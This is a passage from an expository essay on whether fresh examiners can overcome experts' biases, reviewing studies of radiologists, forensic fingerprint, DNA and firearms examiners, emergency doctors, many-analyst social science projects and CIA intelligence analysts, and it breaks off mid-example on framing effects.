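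In Luchins's experiment, people became fixated on a familiar method because of problems they had solved a few minutes earlier, so anyone who had not worked on those problems could help. The Candidate Masters' fixation came from their training, and a new examiner with the same training would share it. In these studies, the people who overcame it were either stronger players or players whose board no longer offered the familiar solution. Bilalić and colleagues did not test whether telling players to assume that the smothered mate was impossible would also work. If it did, experts could try it on themselves.

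## Radiologists, forensic examiners and doctors tested with a prior expectation

The chess players had learned to see the smothered mate over years of play, and nobody had told them anything misleading about the position. Experts at work often also get expectations from a detective, a nurse or a colleague who tells them something about the case before they look at the evidence. A laboratory can keep a detective's opinion from an examiner, but it can't remove what she has learned to look for.

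### Gorillas in lung scans and fingerprints

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether it affects radiologists in their own work. Twenty-four radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A few slices of one scan contained a picture of a gorilla, and only four radiologists noticed it. Most of those who missed it had looked directly at it, unlike the chess players whose eyes stayed on the wrong squares.

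Untrained observers also searched the scans in this study, and none of them saw the gorilla, while four radiologists did. That difference is too small to show that radiologists notice more, but it gives no support to the idea that novices do, even though people often retell the study as proof that training blinds experts to the obvious.

A later experiment did find novices who noticed more. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 Australian fingerprint analysts and 40 novices, mostly students, to decide whether pairs of prints matched. The last of the six pairs contained a gorilla. For half of each group, it was a centimetre high and near the edge of the print, while for the other half it covered almost the whole print and looked like a patch of thickened ridges.

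| | Analysts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Noticed the large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Comparisons judged correctly | 93% | 69% |
| Pairs from different people wrongly called a match | 0% | 25% |
| Average time spent on the last pair | 108 seconds | 55 seconds |

Ridges thicken when a finger presses harder, so analysts learn to ignore their thickness. Robson and Tangen therefore interpret the analysts' failure to see the large gorilla as a sign of skill. The difference between the groups is fragile, because it is no longer significant if people who mentioned the gorilla only when asked afterwards are excluded.

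Even at face value, this result is only modest evidence for the value of fresh eyes. Robson and Tangen hid the gorilla in detail that doesn't help anyone match prints, and the novices, who were better at spotting it, were much worse at matching them. The experiment can't show whether novices would also notice something unexpected that matters. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated traffic stop with an unexpected object that did matter, a gun on the dashboard. About 58% of police trainees missed it, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Hults and colleagues judge the evidence on expertise to be mixed, and most of the studies to be small.

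Training can also draw attention to the wrong place. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists briefly saw a chest X-ray with a nodule on one side before doing an unrelated visual task. The nodule still shifted their attention, but not that of people without medical training.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American who had nothing to do with them. Several other fingerprint experts confirmed the match, and it led to his arrest before the FBI admitted the mistake.

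In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron used the Mayfield scandal to create an expectation. They recruited five examiners, with an average of 17 years of experience, who had never seen Mayfield's print. For each one, they took from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then asked each examiner to look at the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months, but they didn't know that this was the test. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

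Only one of the five called the prints a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain the examiners would not change their minds, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

The researchers compared each examiner with their own earlier judgement, so differences in skill between examiners can't explain the changes. But the study had no comparison group that looked at old prints again without the story, and examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without one. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who received the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least four changes in five would be about 1 in 2,000. The story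 therefore almost certainly had an effect, but with only five examiners tested, the true share who would change their answer could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

Critics objected that the sample was tiny and that ordinary cases don't come with such a dramatic story. Dror and colleagues addressed the sample size in their paper, writing that even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and nobody else had been swayed, about 10% would still have been susceptible. This is a poor answer, because examiners also change their minds roughly 10% of the time without any story.

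National Academies slides describe a better study, a follow-up in which Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight sets of prints each, with more realistic background information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The effect was much smaller than in the original study, and with so few judgements 17% is hard to distinguish from the usual 10%. The 2025 paper also includes its own experiment, in which randomly assigned background information swayed people's judgements of faces.

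Larger experiments with fingerprints have found weaker effects or none. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave six comparisons to 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students. Sixteen of the specialists received conclusions they believed came from an internationally known examiner, with a copy of an official report. Twelve received conclusions from an examiner described only as competent, and 15 received none. Other people's conclusions influenced the students more than the specialists, who mainly became more reluctant to declare a match. The specialists who saw someone else's conclusions made 4 errors, compared with 46 among the students, and the larger number of students explains only a small part of that gap.

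In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave fingerprint examiners and students different amounts of information about a case. Neither withholding the information nor removing only the irrelevant parts changed their judgements. This result is compatible with the earlier studies, because the effect probably depends on how clear the prints are. Dror and colleagues ran experiments with students before 2006 in which an emotional background changed judgements of ambiguous prints but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't. Real crime scenes produce many smudged and partial prints, so a bias limited to these would still matter.

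### A DNA mixture without the case file

Courts usually treat DNA as more objective than fingerprints, but analysts have to interpret a sample that contains several people's DNA. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) uses the records of a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lighter sentence, and those men denied taking part. Under state law, the prosecution couldn't use his testimony without other evidence to support it. The laboratory's analysts concluded that they could not exclude the men as sources of the DNA. If the accomplice's story influenced the analysts, the DNA evidence that made his testimony admissible depended partly on that testimony.

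Dror and Hampikian gave the data to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, who had nine years of experience on average. They received the technical details that the original analysts had used, such as the concentration of DNA in the sample, but no background on the case. Twelve excluded one of the suspects, four called the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original laboratory that he could not be excluded.

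The study can't show that knowing about the plea bargain changed analysts' conclusions, although other authors cite it as evidence of this. Nobody randomly assigned analysts to know about it or not, and the only conclusion from analysts who knew came from a single laboratory, which may have interpreted mixtures more loosely. Dror and Hampikian describe tests by John Butler, of the US standards agency NIST, in which many laboratories analysed identical mixture data. The laboratories' estimates of the chance that a random person would fit the same profile ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion.

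The study shows that analysts in the same laboratory, following the same guidelines, can reach three different conclusions from the same data. Withholding the case file can't prevent this disagreement, since none of the 17 analysts had seen the file. To measure the effect of the plea bargain, a researcher would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the analysts about it.

### What a triage note does to testing for lung clots

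Shortness of breath can be a symptom of heart failure or of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. A patient known to have heart failure may also have a clot, and a doctor who expects heart failure might not check for one. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for this in 108,019 visits by patients with heart failure and shortness of breath to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse who first saw the patient mentioned heart failure in the note on the reason for the visit.

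| After adjusting for differences between patients | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time before the test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Received a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor, so the note's effect can't come from some doctors testing more than others. But nurses don't mention heart failure at random. According to JournalFeed, a site that summarises medical research, 43.6% of the patients whose notes mentioned it had recently been in hospital for heart failure, compared with 25.5% of the others. The site also notes that some of the tests counted as tests for clots have other uses. Perhaps the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure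 were more likely to have a heart problem and less likely to have a clot, in which case the doctors were right to test them less often for clots.

The 30-day figures are the best evidence against this. If the note identified patients at lower risk, fewer of them should have had clots, but the rates were about the same. The margin of error allows for a rate about a fifth lower in these patients, but doctors tested a third fewer of them. With less testing, some of their clots may also have gone undiagnosed, which would make their true rate higher than the recorded one.

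The evidence that the note delayed diagnoses is weaker than the sample size suggests. The note mentioned heart failure in only about 4,400 visits. Before adjustment, doctors found a clot in the emergency department in 0.05% of these, or about two patients, compared with about ten expected at the rate for the other visits. Ly and colleagues also don't know whether any patient was harmed. They acknowledge that patients who blame their heart may tell both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctor may be responding to the patient and not to the note.

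### Blind verification

Many forensic laboratories already ask a second examiner to check the first one's conclusion. In ordinary verification, the second examiner knows that conclusion. In blind verification, the second examiner receives the evidence without it and records their own conclusion before anyone compares the two. The laboratory also has to include some cases in which the first examiner found no match. Otherwise, the second examiner can guess that the first found a match because the case was sent for checking.

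Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, found that in real firearms cases, the odds that a second examiner would disagree with the first about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the check was blind, meaning the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if examiners who know the first conclusion disagree with it in 5% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 21%. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the gap was larger when the first examiner had a higher professional status than the second, which suggests deference.

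Blind examiners disagreed more often, but nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so those who disagreed may have corrected mistakes or made them. Scurich and Albright describe this as the only study of verification in firearms work. They want laboratories to abandon non-blind checks, but say researchers still need to find out how well blind ones work.

In a commercial proficiency test from 2023, about 280 firearms examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One was an easy case, but examiners wrongly declared a match for the other three 19% of the time. A professional committee later asked some of them why. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. A colleague who knew what one examiner had concluded checked his wrong answer and agreed with it. These explanations came from a few people after the fact, so they can't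 show how many of the errors came from expectations.

In a 2024 Rhode Island case, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. According to an article in Scientific American, the examiners focused on the few marks that lined up and overlooked larger differences, and non-blind verification made the problem worse.

Researchers can design tests with known answers, but examiners can object that these are artificial. Accuracy is hard to measure in real cases because nobody knows the truth, as Undark (2026) reports. Dutch police avoided both problems in 2015 and 2016. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes how the police made 21 sets of cartridge cases with known origins and submitted them to the national forensic institute as real cases. Examiners drew 53 conclusions from them. A laboratory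 could test blind verification the same way, by sending some test sets to blind checkers and others to checkers who know the first conclusion.

### Revealing information in a fixed order

Blind verification removes a colleague's opinion, but it leaves another source of bias in place, the suspect's own fingerprint. An examiner who looks at a clear print from the suspect may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. She can't do the comparison without the suspect's print, so the laboratory can only delay it. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed this for DNA, and later authors developed it into linear sequential unmasking, which works as follows for a fingerprint:

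1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone. She marks the features she can see and records how confident she is in them.
2. She receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. She may revise her first analysis, but only within set limits, and the file shows what she changed.
4. She receives other relevant information about the case as late as possible, and only if she needs it.

An expanded version applies to other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains that experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For instance, a pathologist should examine the body before reading about the circumstances of the death. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, quotes an account attributing the FBI laboratory's move towards a linear approach at least partly to circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

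Some forensic scientists reject working without context, as J. I. Thornton did in a 2010 journal letter titled "A rejection of 'working blind' as a cure for contextual bias". The strongest reason to reject it is that some context is relevant. An examiner who knows that a print came from a curved bottle, for example, can allow for distortion. Sequential unmasking answers much of this objection because it gives examiners such information, but not at the start. Dror and Hampikian's study is an example of how to separate relevant from irrelevant context, since the 17 analysts knew how the laboratory had processed the sample but not what the accomplice had said.

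A confession does make a match more likely, but an examiner should ignore it because the jury will hear about it too. If it also influences the examiner's judgment, the jury will count it twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of guilt are even before any evidence, that the confession multiplies them by 10, and that the fingerprint on its own would double them. The correct odds are 20 to 1. If the confession leads the examiner to present the fingerprint as worth a factor of 10, the jury will arrive at 100 to 1.

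This argument does not apply to doctors, who have to decide what is wrong with a patient and should use everything they know. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) notes that accurate base rates can be a useful starting point for a diagnosis. Ly and colleagues propose that the initial note describe symptoms, such as shortness of breath, instead of naming a disease. The patient's history would still be available, but a doctor would read about a patient's heart failure after thinking about what else might cause the symptoms.

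Most of the evidence for sequential unmasking still comes from experiments that show bias, not from tests of the procedure itself. Pena and colleagues found that removing irrelevant information changed nothing, so the procedure may not make examiners more accurate. It is an easy precaution, though, and the record of what the examiner saw before the comparison is useful even if her conclusion stays the same.

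### Why the second examiner needs training

All these remedies rely on a fresh examiner with full training. An untrained person could also work without seeing the case file, but novices in Robson and Tangen's experiment wrongly matched a quarter of the pairs that came from different people. In the experiment by Langenburg and colleagues, untrained students were also more easily swayed by other people's conclusions. Skill in a neighbouring field may not be enough either. Pena and colleagues' fingerprint examiners were better than students at comparing fingerprints but no better at comparing shoe prints.

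Even a trained examiner who is new to a case can make the same errors as the first, as the Candidate Masters did. Withholding the case file from a second fingerprint analyst would not help her notice something she isn't looking for, such as the large gorilla. Hults and colleagues suggest extra reviews by people, including specialists, who have different expectations or are looking for something else. They describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in the routine way missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. The study included only patients with lesions, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the instruction would cause in healthy people. But the results suggest that a hospital may gain more by asking a second radiologist a different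 question than by repeating the first question.

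## Many research teams given the same data

Social scientists have also tested whether they would reach different conclusions from the same data, as the 17 DNA analysts did. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give independent teams the same data set and question, let each team choose its own method, and then compare the teams' choices and answers. The teams get no misleading case file, so any frame that affects the results comes from the analysts themselves.

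### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether football referees are more likely to send off players with dark skin than players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 men in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The data also included details such as each player's position, height, weight and club.

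Sixty-one analysts in 29 teams completed the project, and 55 of them held a master's degree or a doctorate. Each team commented on some of the other teams' methods without seeing the results and could then revise its own methods, which should have made the answers more alike.

The teams reported odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means skin tone made no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

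These figures make the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, and the margin of error for the higher one ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Twenty of the 29 estimates lay between 1.18 and 1.48. Counting significant results also exaggerates the split. Two teams estimated 1.28, but only one had a margin of error narrow enough to exclude 1. Most teams therefore agreed that dark-skinned players received somewhat more red cards, but disagreed about how firm the evidence was.

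### How one control variable changes the answer

Much of the teams' freedom was in choosing control variables, factors that an analyst holds constant to make a comparison fair. All the teams controlled for the number of games a player had played under each referee. 69% also controlled for the player's position and 38% for his height, while three teams controlled only for the number of games. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

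An invented example shows how such a choice can decide the answer. Suppose there are only two clubs, Rovers and Athletic.

| | Dark-skinned players | Light-skinned players |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their games played for Rovers | 80% | 20% |
| Red cards per 1,000 games for Rovers | 6 | 6 |
| Red cards per 1,000 games for Athletic | 3 | 3 |
| Red cards per 1,000 games overall | 5.4 | 3.6 |

An analyst who ignores clubs finds that dark-skinned players receive 50% more red cards, but one who controls for club, comparing players only within each club, finds no difference. Which analysis is better depends on why Rovers gets more cards. If its coach teaches hard tackling, the control removes a difference unrelated to referees' prejudice. But if referees are harsher on Rovers because most of its players are dark-skinned, the control removes the effect of that prejudice. An analyst who thinks of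 clubs as styles of play may add the control automatically, while one who studies discrimination may leave it out. Their frames could therefore change the result even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

In the real project, after the teams had seen one another's results, one team leader noticed that controls for club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. The controls were also flawed because the data listed only each player's current club, while his red cards came from his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used the controls to repeat their analyses without them, then let each team decide which version to report. Molden, a co-author, strongly disagreed with letting the teams decide. He pointed out that 150 to 200 players per league change clubs each year, and called the controls a major mistake rather than a defensible choice.

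### Expertise and prior belief

The teams with the most statistical expertise disagreed with one another as much as the other teams did, so the disagreement doesn't seem to have come from weaker analysts making poor choices. Silberzahn and colleagues identified nine such teams, each of which included a professor and someone who had taught graduate statistics more than twice. Their median estimate was 1.39, compared with 1.30 for the other teams. Teams whose methods won more confidence from their peers also got much the same results as the rest (1.31 against 1.28).

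Prior belief did not predict the results well either. Before they had the data, the team leaders rated how likely it was that referees favoured light-skinned players. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the teams' final estimates. For the leaders' ratings at the end of the project, the correlation was 0.41, which suggests that they changed their minds to fit their results. But with 29 teams, the true correlation for the earlier ratings could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49, so the study can't rule out a moderate influence.

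The rating also recorded only whether a leader expected an effect, not how the leader thought about clubs, positions or tackling. Two analysts with the same expectation could still choose different controls because they had trained in different fields.

In the chess experiments, a shared pattern led the Candidate Masters to the same answer. The statisticians had no such pattern in common, so asking several of them revealed uncertainty that one analysis would have hidden.

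### Immigration and support for social policy

Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) repeated the design in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, with 161 researchers in 73 teams and a more political question. The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions and health care. They all used the same international surveys and began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect.

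The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. According to *The replication crisis* (2022), a University of Luxembourg press release about the study, the researchers' expertise and expectations could not explain the differences either.

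Part of the spread in results may exist because the teams tested several hypotheses rather than one, as Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. They could choose between two main measures of immigration and among six measures of support, covering jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. If immigration reduced support for public housing but not for pensions, two teams could report different answers and both be correct. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis.

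That is a fair defence of the design, but Engzell's point affects how to interpret the results, because some of what looks like disagreement among experts is disagreement about what the question means. A follow-up to the red-card project suggests the same. In the follow-up, more than 40 analysts studied gender and status in intellectual debates and had to decide for themselves how to measure concepts such as academic status. Silberzahn and colleagues report that the estimates varied even more than for red cards, and that some analysts found significant effects in opposite directions.

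### Whether the teams' politics predicted their estimates

Before the immigration teams began their analyses, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to sort 71 of the teams into 31 that favoured immigration, nine that opposed it and 31 in between. They compared the teams' 1,253 estimates after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The gap between these two groups equalled a move from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

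Five choices accounted for 68% of this gap. They included whether to combine the questions about jobs, health and other services into one measure, and whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year. No single choice mattered much, but certain combinations produced strongly positive or strongly negative estimates. Only teams that opposed immigration used the combinations with the most negative results, and only teams that favoured it used those with the most positive.

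Borjas and Breznau argue that the original study missed this pattern because it controlled for the teams' choices of method. If politics affects the estimates through those choices, the control hides the effect. This is the same problem as in the example of the two football clubs. They also suggest that the pattern could arise innocently, if researchers stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story, as some of the chess players may have done with the smothered mate.

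The evidence for the pattern is fragile. The average estimates of the two groups differed by 0.033 on the study's scale before the adjustments and by 0.085 after them. Most of that increase came from adjusting for discipline. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and some researchers may have hidden such views from the organisers.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They found that 80 estimates from four teams had effectively dropped out of the comparison. As the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains, each of these teams was alone in its disciplinary category, so adjusting for discipline absorbed its results completely and left nothing to compare with its politics. The four teams' results contradicted the ideology hypothesis,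 and the effect was no longer significant once Auspurg and Brüderl included them. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all of them close to the original.

Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the charge of a coding error was "simply false" and that their conclusions needed no correction. In their original paper, they had tried 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88% of them at a lenient 10% significance threshold.

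In effect, the two sides ran a many-analyst study with two teams and reached opposite conclusions. Counting versions can't settle the argument, because each side decided which versions to count. In a similar dispute over a different article, Auspurg argued that results become more reliable when researchers consider only "justified" models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers disagree about which models are justified. On immigration, an effect that depends on how the analyst classifies four teams is too weak to show that politics biased the results, and nine teams on one side are too few to show that it didn't.

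### One hundred published studies, reanalysed

Organisers may pick questions they expect to divide the analysts, which would make experts look less consistent than they usually are. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a project that reduced this problem by sampling 100 published studies from across these fields. For each study, at least five researchers used the original data to test the same claim in whatever way they thought best. In total, 457 researchers carried out 504 reanalyses.

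Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion in only 34 of the 100 studies. Agreement was more common for experiments (82% of reanalyses) than for observational studies (69%), which usually leave an analyst with more choices.

Analysts in the project who rated their statistical expertise higher were neither more nor less likely to confirm the original result, and experience in a matching field made no striking difference. Analysts who already knew the original paper agreed with it more often than the others (83% against 73%), but they produced only 41 of the reanalyses, so the difference could be due to chance.

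These findings are weak evidence about novices because most of the analysts rated themselves near the top of the ten-point scale, and none of these projects compared trained analysts with untrained people. Differences in skill among researchers explained little of the disagreement, but skill may still be necessary, since a person who had never used a statistics program might not have produced a usable analysis.

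The drop in average effect, from 0.73 standard deviations in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, may matter more for judging the value of fresh eyes. The original researchers may have chosen methods that favoured their hypothesis, while newcomers with nothing invested in it did not. But some reanalysts may have hoped to find something new, which would have pushed them towards disagreement. They also had the published papers, so they were not strictly fresh examiners.

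### Studies that would need a known answer

A many-analyst study can test whether experts converge, and whether their skill or beliefs predict their results, but it can't show who is right, because nobody knows the true answer. The median odds ratio of 1.31 for red cards may be a good estimate, but all 29 teams lacked the same information, such as how each player behaved on the pitch. If dark-skinned players more often had roles that required risky tackles, every team could have been wrong in the same direction. The analysts were aware of this. At the end, 78% agreed that the relationship was positive but its cause was unknown, while agreement that referees' bias was the likely cause averaged only 3.4 out of 7.

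Ratings from other experts are a poor substitute for a known answer, because reviewers who share assumptions tend to approve of methods that fit them. In the immigration project, participants scored other teams' methods without seeing the results. Teams with moderate views on immigration scored highest on average, and teams that favoured immigration scored lowest. Borjas and Breznau point out that reviewers may have rewarded conventional methods that tended to confirm the earlier finding of no effect, and that an unconventional method could still be closer to the truth.

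Organisers could avoid this by giving teams simulated data with a known effect, much as the Dutch police made cartridge cases of known origin. They could also test frames directly by randomly assigning teams different background information. Human teams are expensive to recruit, and some researchers now use AI models as analysts instead. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a system that varies both the model and the framing of its instructions, so that researchers can experiment on the analysis process. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a full experiment with AI agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents disagreed about as much as human teams had, but they tried a narrower range of methods. Agreement among agents would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among human teams that a result holds up under other reasonable methods.

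## Intelligence analysts: the mind-set argument, framing tests and scored forecasts

Unlike the teams that analysed red cards and immigration, intelligence analysts sometimes find out whether they were right, because many of their judgements are forecasts. Their profession also has its own theory of how expertise misleads people, which comes largely from Richards Heuer of the CIA.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He reviewed research on how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information and selected the experiments that seemed most useful to analysts. The book applies these laboratory findings to intelligence work but does not measure how well analysts perform.

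### Why the specialist may notice last

Heuer uses "mind-set" to mean a frame of expectations. An analyst who covers Egypt, for example, expects certain things of its president, army and neighbours, and uses those expectations to judge which of the day's reports matter. Heuer thought analysts could not work without a mind-set, because the volume of material would otherwise overwhelm them.

Mind-sets form quickly and change slowly. People fit new information into the picture they already have, so they need more and clearer evidence to recognise something unexpected than something expected. Intelligence also arrives a little at a time, so each report may look slightly odd without being odd enough to overturn a settled view. An analyst who compares today's reports only with yesterday's may never consider the oddities together. Once she has put her view in writing, she and her organisation have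 a further reason to defend it.

Heuer concluded that when events take a sudden turn, the experienced specialist may be among the last to see it, because the people who know most "have the most to unlearn". He gave the example of German reunification, when some specialists on Germany needed prodding from supervisors with more general knowledge before they accepted what was happening. He also remarked that an analyst new to a country may produce accurate insights that colleagues have missed after ten years on the same problem.

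The newcomer in Heuer's argument is a trained analyst with a new assignment, not a novice. Heuer dismissed the idea of avoiding preconceptions altogether as "ignorance or self-delusion" and advised analysts to write down their assumptions so that colleagues could challenge them. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, agreed in the book's foreword that experts fall into the same traps as everyone else, but called attacks on expertise "grossly misplaced".

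### Red spades and blurred pictures

In one of the perception experiments behind Heuer's argument, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman flashed playing cards on a screen. Some were fakes, such as red spades. People identified the normal cards faster and more accurately than the fakes, even after they learned that the pack contained fakes. Another demonstration uses a series of drawings in which a man gradually becomes a woman. One drawing in the middle, seen alone, looks equally like either. People who start at the man's end keep seeing a man long after a newcomer would see a woman, and the same happens in reverse.

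In 1964, Bruner and Mary Potter published the experiment closest to an analyst's work. They projected blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog standing on grass, and slowly brought them into focus. People needed a clearer picture to recognise the subject if they had started with a blurrier one or had looked at the blur for longer. Heuer argues that people guess early, grow confident in the guess, and fit the improving picture to it until the contradiction becomes too obvious to miss.

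If the same happens in intelligence, an analyst who follows a crisis from the first faint reports is at a disadvantage to a policymaker who first looks at it later, when the evidence is better. Heuer was right to make this point conditionally, because an analyst builds her view over years and mostly from correct information, whereas someone who mistakes a hydrant for something else has held that view for only seconds. An analyst whose job is to give early warning also can't wait for better evidence.

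More importantly, the experiment did not test expertise. Everyone knows what a dog looks like, and the groups differed only in how blurred the picture was when they began and how long they looked. The result supports bringing in an examiner who has not yet seen the evidence, but not one who lacks knowledge of the subject.

### Egypt's air force and the war of 1973

In *Combatting Mind-Set*, Jack Davis, who practised and taught analysis at the CIA for half a century, endorsed the scholar Klaus Knorr's verdict that analysts' reliance on mind-set is "both inevitable and indispensable". He compared mind-set to nuclear power plants, which work very well between disasters. Most stable countries stay stable, most ruinous economic policies keep doing damage, and most long-serving leaders avoid disastrous initiatives, so an analyst who expects more of the same will usually be right and will finish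 the paper on time. But she will be slow to recognise revolutions, surprise attacks and economic turning points. In some of the cases Davis knew, the more expert the analyst was, the longer this took.

His best example is the Yom Kippur War, which he describes in a chapter reprinted in Bruce's *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016). On 6 October 1973, the CIA's analysts told Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, that war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria was unlikely. Kissinger had learned from other sources hours earlier that it had begun.

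The analysts had seen both Arab armies mobilise, but they took this for training or for defence against a feared Israeli attack. They reasoned that shrewd rulers do not start wars they will lose badly. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force in 1967, and the analysts assumed Egypt needed several more years to rebuild it. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, encouraged that belief while planning to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet-supplied missiles. Ten years later, the analysts' supervisor recalled that they had put off raising the alarm until they saw one particular sign, then another, and that the war had started by the time they saw the third.

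At least one person who knew less about the region had been more worried. The chairman of the committee responsible for worldwide warnings was ready to raise the alarm in two successive weekly reports. Both times he called in the CIA's Middle East experts and deferred to them, because they had long focused on the region and he had only recently begun to read about it in any detail.

This case is weaker evidence than it appears that a generalist can see what specialists miss. The witnesses told their stories after the war, when hindsight bias could have made them remember being more worried than they were. The case is also in the record because the specialists were wrong. If, to take invented figures, specialists talked a worried generalist out of an alarm 50 times and were right 48 times, a course on intelligence failures would teach the other two. Davis, who ran such a course, acknowledged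 that anecdotes are no substitute for surveys or controlled experiments.

A senior analyst who had misjudged events in Germany in 1989 spoke of "a nearly perfect correlation" between the depth of colleagues' expertise and the time they took to see what was happening. The analyst had no motive to flatter newcomers, but nobody had measured the expertise or the delay, so the same caution applies here.

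Davis's cases better support the narrower point that senior people can stop a correct view from reaching readers. He admitted that he had once delayed a junior analyst's paper on a Latin American country because it contradicted his own opinion, and that events soon proved him wrong. In 1989, another CIA analyst argued in a draft that the old obstacles to German reunification no longer kept it off the agenda. Colleagues each asked for small corrections, and a senior reviewer then removed most of the argument from the summary. Both papers came from professional analysts who had studied the country in question.

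Davis suggested that analysts from other divisions review drafts as "mind-set coaches", because a reader who knows little of the substance will concentrate on the quality of the argument. Such a reader might have asked why Egypt needed an air force to start a war. Davis did not test the idea, and a specialist would still have to answer the coach's question.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Some psychologists have tested intelligence personnel directly, using choices whose wording changes while the facts stay the same. In one example of such a choice, a disease outbreak would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One programme will save 200 for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The same programmes can also be described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance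 that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

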